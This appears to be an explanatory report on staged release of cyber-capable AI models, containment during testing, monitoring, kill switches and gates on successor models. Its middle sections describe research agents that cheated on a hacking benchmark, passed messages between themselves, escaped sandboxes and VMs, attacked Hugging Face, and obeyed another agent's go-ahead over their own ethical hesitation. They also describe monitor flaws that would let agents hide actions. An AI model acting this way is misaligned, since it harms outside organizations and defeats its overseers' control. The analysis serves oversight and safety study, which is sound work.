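In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the largest GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their copy came out about six months after OpenAI announced the original and more than two months before OpenAI released it.

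OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so it could not undo any stage of the release. Developers that host their models can instead stage the release by user, and can remove users as well as add them.

### The controls on a hosted model

Suppose Tern, the invented model from earlier, is very good at finding security flaws. Its developer wants hospitals and software companies to use this ability before criminals can.

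Staged access might start with a list of approved users. Google's Fairwind Program, for example, gives selected organizations early access to the company's cybersecurity models. Google gave priority to three groups, according to Flynn (2026) in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*: governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power networks, and technology platforms on which much other software depends. When one of these platforms repairs a flaw, it may protect millions of people outside the program. Google checks each applicant's background, including its security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

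Approving an organization doesn't settle which of its people may use the model. A large bank has many thousands of employees, and a thief could gain access with just one of their passwords. Fairwind therefore requires each person to log in individually with a phishing-resistant method, such as a physical security key. Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident-response or penetration-testing teams (penetration testers attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses). Partners must track who uses the model and may not share or resell access.

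Caps on use limit how much damage a bad user can do before anyone notices. They matter because safeguards sometimes fail and attackers can try again. If Tern's filters block 90% of disguised attack requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer suspends the account after three attempts, the chance falls to 27%. A criminal with many accounts can get around the cap, so it works best with identity checks. Caps can also hinder defenders, because a hospital scanning all of its software may need far more requests than a criminal looking for one way in.

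A developer can also try to remove selected capabilities, but in practice this usually means blocking their use, because hacking skill is hard to separate from general programming skill. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April 2026, on security tasks. The model's hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A developer that wanted the coding without the hacking would therefore have to train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch the ones it doesn't refuse.

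Google's filters include probes, which are small programs that read the numbers a model computes internally while it handles a request and estimate whether the request is for help with a cyberattack. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes tests of these probes against long inputs, conversations with several turns, and attackers who changed tactics in response. It found that the probes needed varied training examples as well as a design that coped with long inputs. Pairing probes with a language model instructed to judge requests gave the best accuracy. Probes use little enough compute to screen every request, so a developer can save the language model, which uses more, for doubtful cases.

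Trusted defenders may need what these filters block, so developers sometimes give them a separate version. A developer can train a specialist model for them. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model with extra training in finding and patching flaws, and offered it only to governments and trusted partners. Alternatively, a developer can relax the restrictions on its ordinary model, which gives defenders the strongest model available but makes a stolen login much more valuable. Fairwind partners may use their version for authorized attack simulations, analysing malicious software and taking programs apart to see how they work.

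Finally, the developer needs conditions for widening access. For Tern, it could add 500 organizations once the first 50 had completed 20,000 tasks without a serious breach and outside testers had failed to get past the filters. Or it could announce that the next group will join in two weeks. The second plan is simpler for customers, but bad news during those two weeks would not automatically stop the expansion.

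### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to selected organizations under Project Glasswing, an effort to find and fix flaws in important software. The named partners included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and more than 40 organizations in total were to have access, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

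Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. OpenBSD's developers fixed that one, but 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and Anthropic had not yet reported how many of them it had validated.

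Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported about 50 partners and more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws found since the launch, or over 220 a day. Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify flaws, report them to the right developers and patch them, and no longer by finding them.

The 10,000 is a count of discoveries. The April figure implies that about 1% of flaws had been dealt with, but it covers only those the model had found before the program began. Neither figure gives the number of flaws developers had fixed by the time access widened, which would be the best measure of what the delay achieved.

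Anthropic later expanded the program. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes partners sharing methods and hiring outside help to sort through the model's findings. In it, Anthropic promises to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the repaired software into use.

Mythos Preview was still restricted on 30 September, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an Agence France-Presse report in Arab News. But by June, Anthropic had publicly released other models under the Mythos and Fable names, though the US government briefly forced it to suspend them. If those models had similar hacking skills behind their safeguards, the first Glasswing partners had a head start of about two months.

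### GPT-6 Astra's split release

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High for cybersecurity. In August 2026, after further tests and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its next model. It finalized Astra's rating on 1 September. OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal.

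OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to users in stages at the US government's request. With Astra, it staged access to particular abilities as well. Ordinary customers got a version that refused advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers got the full cybersecurity features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to widen access to those features later through Daybreak Blue, its program for defensive security work.

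According to Fortune (2026), the testers included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access program for cybersecurity. OpenAI described them as people and organizations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, but would not name them. Withholding the names may protect testers from hackers trying to steal their access, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI chose the testers well.

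The split depends on the ordinary version reliably refusing prohibited requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. The other 8.5% still got through, and OpenAI warned that the protections might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

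An access list also does little about a model that exceeds its instructions. No malicious user had asked AISI's simulated Astra to attack targets outside its exercise. A hospital's security team could pass every background check and still have the model break into someone else's server. OpenAI relies on alignment training and monitoring for that problem. Its testers need both as much as ordinary customers do, and may need them more because their version has fewer restrictions.

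OpenAI kept this split for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

### Gemini 4 Argon's thirteen days

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would be "rolling out soon". Google first released it only to vetted defenders in the Fairwind Program, and voluntarily gave the US government early access. Thousands of Google employees were already using it, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*.

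Google planned to use feedback from the early group to improve its safeguards before the public launch. Paying developers and subscribers to Google AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, would get access next, but Google gave no date. Its trusted defenders and its own teams would get Argon without the cybersecurity restrictions. Google also reported that the security company Wiz had used Argon to find a critical flaw that exposed personal data in software used by hospitals around the world, and that other advanced models had missed it.

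The wait ended after thirteen days, on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. In the Gemini app and Google's AI search mode, Argon was open only to subscribers to the Pro and Ultra plans, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, although the announcement's title described it as available "for everyone". Pro cost $20 a month in the United States. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* confirmed that people on the free plan were still waiting.

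Google limited the version with looser cybersecurity restrictions to vetted specialists, according to Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*, a Ukrainian news report. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* adds that Google would open Fairwind to hundreds more partners. Fairwind already had more than 650 partners when it launched on 2 September.

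Since 13 October, anyone willing to pay has been able to use the restricted version of Argon. Access to the less restricted version is still limited, and Google is expanding it more slowly.

### What the waiting time bought

A delay can give a company time to learn about the model, improve its safeguards, or get problems in the outside world repaired. These are easy to confuse because a company that achieved only one of them can truthfully say it used the delay "for safety". For example, it might learn that a filter fails without fixing it, or fix the filter while flaws in hospital software remain unrepaired.

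| Model | What the delay mainly produced | Evidence | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Information | Credibility ratings, detection rates and a search for misuse | OpenAI and university researchers |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found, and some repairs | Over 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May; 99% of the earlier ones still open in April | Anthropic and its partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards | 91.5% of prohibited requests refused, against 59% for an older model | OpenAI |
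| Gemini 4 Argon | Further testing of safeguards | Google's description of its work, and one flaw in hospital software | Google and Wiz |

The best evidence about information comes from GPT-2, partly because outside researchers produced some of it and measured the same thing at each model size. The evidence for the other two benefits is weaker. Astra's refusal rate is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but comparing two different models doesn't show how much OpenAI improved Astra's safeguards in the weeks before release. Comparing Astra in early August with Astra in September would have been more useful.

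The same is true of Argon. Finance.ua reports that Google spent the interval testing its protections further, which is plausible. To show that the thirteen days mattered, Google would need to say what those tests found and what it changed as a result. If Google changed nothing, the delay may still have been a useful check, but it would have provided information without improving the safeguards.

Glasswing is the only one of these cases whose main purpose was to repair other people's software. Outsiders can check some of its results, because developers who patch a flaw usually publish the patch. The total of 10,000 is harder to check, because it isn't safe to publish a list of unfixed flaws. A good progress report would track each month's discoveries, giving the number confirmed by experts, the number patched by developers, and the number whose patches users had installed.

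### What a small group will miss

Fifty careful organizations will probably not find a rare fault. If a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks, and each of 50 partners gives it 200 tasks, the chance that any of them sees the fault is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

A problem that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would happen about ten times a day after public release, assuming a million tasks a day. Even if early-access partners see no problems in 10,000 tasks, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

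The group also differs from the public in ways that more tasks would not fix. Security professionals rarely try to deceive the model they depend on, and they aren't much like a teenager asking for advice or a criminal looking for a weak filter. Google partly made up for this by having internal and external teams attack Argon's safeguards.

Supporters of staged access can reply that the first group only has to find the common faults. A next group ten times larger will find faults that are ten times rarer, while far fewer people are exposed than in a full release. Like testing after release, this works only for faults that cause limited harm. A company that goes from a few hundred partners to the general public in thirteen days also skips most of the intermediate group sizes that make the argument persuasive.

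### Who gets on the list

Early access is valuable, and the companies that grant it had a commercial reason to favour good customers, although the evidence here doesn't show that any of them chose partners for that reason. Anthropic's Glasswing included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so a smaller competitor outside it had reason to feel that Anthropic had given its rivals an advantage. Organizations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs those that are not yet customers to a page about getting started. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

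The best defence of these lists is that they start with the organisations whose repairs help the most people. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including the partners' competitors. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), the independent software developer Simon Willison accepted the basic case for restricting Mythos Preview and gave weight to the software industry's need for time to prepare before such abilities spread.

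That argument supports giving some organizations early access, such as the Linux Foundation, but it is less clear why one bank should get a head start over another. Developers could make selection fairer by publishing their criteria, answering applications by a deadline and reserving places for small organizations that maintain widely used software. Fairwind's ban on resale stops partners from charging others for access, but it doesn't stop them from securing their own products months before a competitor can.

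Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects to the developer controlling the process at all. It wants independent, structured checks before deployment to replace companies' voluntary oversight. An outside body would have less reason to favour paying customers, but it would need enough expert staff to decide quickly, because defenders can't use the model while their applications are under review.

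### Defenders left outside

A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains popular free software may face the same attackers as a Glasswing partner without the same tools. Developers have offered them weaker substitutes. Anthropic released Claude Security, which scans code using Anthropic's public models, and any Google Cloud customer can use Google's CodeMender to repair code with publicly available models. Google's charitable arm has also put $36 million into 35 cybersecurity clinics, which have given free help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities in the United States.

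Anthropic's original agreements required Glasswing partners to keep their findings confidential, but in May it let them publish those findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. Defenders outside the program could then learn which of their systems needed attention.

Attackers can read the same reports. They can also compare a program before and after an update to work out which flaw was repaired, then exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the new version. Publishing a patch therefore protects people who update quickly but can increase the danger to those who don't. It makes more sense to give outsiders the patch along with help installing it than to keep flaws secret for longer, because an attacker with a similar model might find the flaws independently.

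### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Glasswing's partners found more than 220 serious flaws a day. If developers could repair 100 a day, a rate invented for illustration, the backlog would grow by at least 120 a day and reach at least 5,400 after 45 days. Clearing it would take at least another 54 days, even if nobody found anything new. Anthropic described this problem in May. False alarms make it worse because volunteers spend time disproving them instead of fixing real flaws.

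Critics can fairly question creating such a backlog, because a list of thousands of unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to a thief, and each additional partner is another place to steal part of it from. But the flaws existed before anyone listed them, and defenders can't repair what they don't know about. They can also start with the flaws that are easiest to exploit or that affect the most people, so even a modest number of repairs could remove much of the danger.

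Models can also speed up repairs. Flynn claims that CodeMender, working with Google's specialist cyber model, can produce a tested patch in minutes where manual repair takes weeks. If that holds outside Google's examples, writing the patch will no longer be the slowest part. Someone responsible for the software still has to review the patch, and users still have to install it. A hospital may need to check that an update doesn't disrupt its medical equipment and find a safe time to take the system offline.

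## Can a model be contained while it is tested?

A developer has to run a model to test it, and the test itself can harm outsiders long before any customer gets access. The danger is greatest in tests of hacking ability. To elicit a model's full ability, testers switch off its refusals and filters, give it a target, and score it on whether it breaks in. The model may be the company's most capable, and it may not have finished its safety and alignment training, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so the testers have little evidence yet about how it behaves.

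In July 2026, OpenAI ran such tests on models without ordinary guardrails because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Containment therefore depended mostly on the sandbox.

### Realism against isolation

The safest place for such a test would be an air-gapped system, which has no connection to any outside network. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, cybersecurity experts argued that the models best at hacking may need to be tested on one, as Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*.

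People who have worked at OpenAI think containing a model during testing is harder than it sounds. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) describes September posts in which an anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote that training uses many different tools and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments. Almost every post drew five to ten comments telling the company to just unplug its models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that research teams would then more or less have to move into the data centres. He also doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

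Isolation can also make a test less informative. An agent that will browse the web for customers needs websites to practise on, but a stored copy of the web goes out of date, and its pages may not respond as real ones would. A model that notices this might behave better or worse than usual, and AISI could not rule out that possibility in its simulation with Astra.

Keeping safeguards on during a test also limits what a developer can learn. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during the same hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. A test with those protections would have been far safer, but OpenAI would have learned less about what a thief could do with stolen weights, since a thief would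 not install them. A developer could run the protected version first and save the unprotected run for its most isolated machines. These need not be the machines that thousands of researchers use every day, which would somewhat weaken the engineer's objection.

### Several barriers around one model

Most test environments fall between an air gap and an ordinary office network in how isolated they are. Suppose Tern's developer tests whether the model can break into a copy of a hospital's patient database. Its engineers would normally put several barriers around Tern, so that one mistake doesn't let it out.

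The engineers would start by limiting Tern's privileges, giving it a login for the copied database and no other passwords. Tern's commands would run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the engineers can delete if Tern wrecks it. The network around that machine would block traffic to the internet, to the company's other systems and to other copies of Tern. A monitor, usually another AI model, would read Tern's actions and chain of thought and raise an alarm if something looked wrong. The engineers would also need a quick way to stop the run, so that Tern couldn't keep working while people discussed the alarm.

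Imperfect barriers can be very strong in combination, provided that they fail for separate reasons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in any one run Tern has a 5% chance of getting past each of the first three barriers. If these chances are independent, it gets past all three in 0.05³ of runs, or 1 in 8,000. This sounds safe, but developers run a great many tests. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape is:

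1 − (1 − 0.05³)^10,000 ≈ 71%

If two of the barriers depend on the same software, so that one flaw opens both, the chance of escape in a single run rises to 0.05², or 1 in 400, and the developer should expect about 25 escapes in 10,000 runs. Agents that can exchange messages raise the risk further, because only one of them has to find the flaw.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents began getting around their restrictions two months before they attacked Hugging Face. On 12 May 2026, during RL training of new research models, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May, but OpenAI found that the leaders who handled the next alarm did not know how the agents were communicating or why this mattered.

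That alarm came on 4 July, when heavy activity by the agents knocked the shared service offline. The security team closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. For 198 of these, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident, and some may have no known solution. These 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the problems the agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could not solve a problem rarely gave up. They searched for answers elsewhere, first in a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and then at Hugging Face.

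Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed. But they had read online that the test also checked how a solver found the answer, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

The main intrusion began on 11 July. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private test data into a public dataset. In its August 2026 investigation, METR estimated that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack.

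Reports differ on how many other services were compromised. At the end of July, Alspach reported four compromised services in total. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) listed Hugging Face and four others. One of the two may have misread whether OpenAI's four included Hugging Face.

Some agents declined to take part, and one described the attack in its chain of thought as clearly unethical. Another recognised that it had no authority to attack an outside company and paused, but resumed after a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Training had evidently given the models some restraint, but other agents could persuade them to abandon it. OpenAI concluded that the episode was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

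Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note between agents. By then, agents had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Staff connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Citing OpenAI's talk at a security conference, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

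OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, although it already used them on many of its RL runs and on most of its employees' coding agents. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor with hindsight for its investigation. An earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it, and an internal team had already seen the warning signs in May without any monitor.

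Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to examine just the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers worked at OpenAI over six days. METR's own summary, reposted by beSpacific (2026), lists the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure as out of scope. The account of May and June therefore depends on OpenAI's word. However, OpenAI's own technical report acknowledges that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

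### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a model it used only internally had breached three real organizations during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured. The earliest incident was in April, about three months before the disclosure. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

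Misconfiguration is in one way more worrying than the unknown software flaws behind the July break-in, because a model needs no unusual skill to exploit it. A model in a hacking test is instructed to attack, so if a wrong setting connects it to the real internet, it can attack a stranger's computer while faithfully following its instructions. Better alignment helps only if the model identifies the target as real.

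Models from Meta and Google also caused breaches, in their case during tests run by Irregular, the security company that assessed GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability. Outside testers are valuable because they don't share the developer's blind spots or its interest in a good result, but they add a second organization whose settings have to be right. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can still cut off its output, but it may not be able to see what is happening on the contractor's network or know that it needs to intervene. A contract for such a test should say who watches the run, who can stop it, and how soon each side must report a problem to the other and to any victim.

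### OpenAI's September incident

By September, OpenAI had removed live internet access from frontier training and given its models an offline substitute, but an agent still got out that month and contacted an outside chatbot. The known damage was slight, and this time a monitor detected the problem and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run was expected to stop automatically and didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

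In August, OpenAI had told its staff to pause any activity that set off an alert of the most severe kind, unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert was of that kind, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI had still improved a great deal since the summer, when its agents' unauthorized activity went on for weeks before the company understood it.

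ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement from OpenAI that supports 20 September as the date of the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause ending on 1 October lasted 11 days, which also supports 20 September. A syndicated report on NDTV gives the date as 2 September, which is probably a misprint.

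These cases are probably not the only ones. OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since July and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Unauthorized activity can be much less serious than a breach, so this is not a count of break-ins, but it suggests that outsiders were finding out slowly. In July, OpenAI went public two days after its alert, so most of its delay came from failing to notice the attack. A rule requiring prompt disclosure would not have helped much there without better monitoring.

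### An offline copy of the web

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without internet access. Its agents still get browsers, coding tools and other software, but they use them on a stored, indexed copy of web material. They may communicate only with authorized agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some evaluations may still use it. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it hasn't said what those safeguards would have to achieve. InfoCom reports that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

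OpenAI's arrangement is stricter than a normal sandbox but isn't an air gap. After July, the company kept some connections for measuring performance, logging and checking identities. It then had teams of AI agents, running on its most capable hacking models, look for weaknesses. The agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access in almost every one of these services, Business Standard reports. They also escaped from virtual machines and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI repaired the flaws, added checks to its monitoring and reported problems to the makers of the affected software.

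According to OpenAI, its agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". Routes that are difficult to use, or that a monitor would notice, may still exist. OpenAI therefore still relies on its monitors to catch some escapes and on its staff or software to respond in time. It has reserved computing power for further attacks of this kind, and the results now form part of the safety cases that determine whether frontier training can go ahead. This is a sensible use of a dangerous ability, but the failure of today's agents to find a flaw is only weak evidence that a stronger model will also fail in six months.

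OpenAI also changed its training to make its models less likely to try to escape. Its graders, which score a model's work during training, now reward it for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New training tasks teach models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. Both changes respond to failures in July, when agents kept working on apparently impossible problems and took orders from one another. The changes should make escapes rarer, but testers can't rely on them when a model has not finished this training.

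### A stop within 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central control for stopping a research model's output. Each research job must register with it and receive an identification number. If the model will act as an agent, the job also needs an approved safety case. Before each output, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room withdraws that permission. The researcher's code can keep running and sending requests, but it receives no output (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models*, 2026).

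This design doesn't rely on the job to obey a shutdown order. If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, frontier research models produce nothing until it works again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI planned to extend this rule to its other research within days, and the company continually checks for models running outside the system.

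The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the system briefly stores permissions to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI counts it from the moment Control Room receives the order, so it excludes the time a monitor takes to notice a problem and the time people take to decide what to do. In September, those two and a half hours were the larger problem, and a faster switch would have made little difference if staff had still been unsure whether to use it. OpenAI has since made work stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, 日本時事新聞 reports. Other kinds of misbehaviour may still need a human decision.

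Stopping a model's output doesn't undo what it has already done, and a program that it started earlier might keep running. An automatic stop triggered by a false alarm also interrupts legitimate research and gives staff a reason to loosen the rules. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room, how many false alarms led to a stop, or any independent measurements of the system's speed.

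### What METR and Redwood found in October

On 22 October, METR and Redwood published a summary of a second investigation, into the monitoring system for OpenAI's internal agents. Each group sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so their findings don't cover the containment that OpenAI rebuilt afterwards.

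External evaluators of OpenAI's AI monitoring system found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Another flaw could in principle have let Codex agents get around security restrictions and do anything the employee running them was allowed to do. The evaluators were looking for weaknesses and did not report that any agent had used these.

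They also estimated that the system could monitor between 75% and 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports. The remaining traffic was outside the system, and a monitor can also miss misbehaviour in the traffic it reads.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed, and said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

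An outside check of the present system would be fairly simple to design. Evaluators could stage misbehaviour in training runs without warning the staff on duty, then record how often the monitors detect it and how long the model's output takes to stop. This would measure the whole delay, including the time before Control Room's 35 seconds begin.

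## Can a gate hold back a successor model?

Containment limits what a model can reach while its developer tests it, but it neither stops the developer from using that model to build a stronger one nor delays the stronger model. To do either, a gate has to come well before public release.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued for earlier gates in January 2025. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys work because the main danger is to the customer, who gets the product only after testing. But a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even before the company releases it. Thieves might steal its weights, or employees might misuse it in secret. The model might also pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside hardware.

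A developer can end the risk from customers' or staff's use of a model by withdrawing their access, but thieves can still steal a trained model even if nobody ever uses it again. METR therefore wanted developers to secure their weights before building more powerful models, to forecast those models' abilities, and at a minimum to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It still considered tests before release necessary. Three months later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly matched these recommendations by requiring safeguards during development for models at the Critical level.

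The argument about misbehaving models gained much better evidence in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that, months before the attack, two employees e-mailed senior executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and that the executives ignored them. The evidence on theft is weaker. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, reports that an unauthorized group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. However, using a hosted model is much less serious than possessing its weights.

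METR's 2025 essay mentioned only in passing that models might automate AI research. That possibility has since become a main reason for holding back successors, especially after METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, largely with AI's help. If Tern writes code for Tern 2 during three months of pre-release testing, the release gate gives the developer three months of help from a model that nobody else can use.

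### Four places to stop

Pretraining produces a base model, and RL turns it into one or more finished models. The finished models then help make the next base model by writing code, producing training data or grading other models' work. A developer can interrupt this cycle in four places.

| Measure | What stops | What can continue | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone pretraining | Creation of a new base model | Training, sale and research use of existing models | Anthropic, from November 2026 to January 2027 |
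| Stop an RL run or set conditions for it | Further training of a model on tasks | Pretraining, smaller runs and use of saved checkpoints, unless the developer stops those too | OpenAI, August and September 2026 |
| Bar a new model from research on future models | Its help in building stronger models | The same research by people and older models, and any exempt work | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
| Abandon a line of models | Release of a model and further training from it | Other lines, and new lines from the same base | GPT-6.1 Astra, in part |

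A developer can abandon one model and keep the rest of its line, so abandonment can be less strict than it sounds. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Abandoning the whole line would have meant giving up the base too, along with the months of computing that went into it.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

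After the Hugging Face attack and the first signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". It used the time to attack its own research environments and extend its monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A pause limited to models intended for deployment might not have covered the research model behind most of the July damage. But OpenAI had also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet.

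OpenAI ended that second stop gradually. It first restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. By 19 August, some of Astra's training and tests met the new standards, but staff had yet to move many other workloads to upgraded environments. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work. The changes were expensive, partly because monitoring added an estimated 20% to the monitored models' computing use.

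OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer, until 28 August according to its *Path to Astra*. In the meantime it ran smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment". Starting small makes sense because a fault is likely to do less damage in a small run. However, a company can also learn from small runs how to make the large one succeed, so work on the successor probably didn't stop. "More evidence" is also an easy condition to meet, since almost any favourable result would count.

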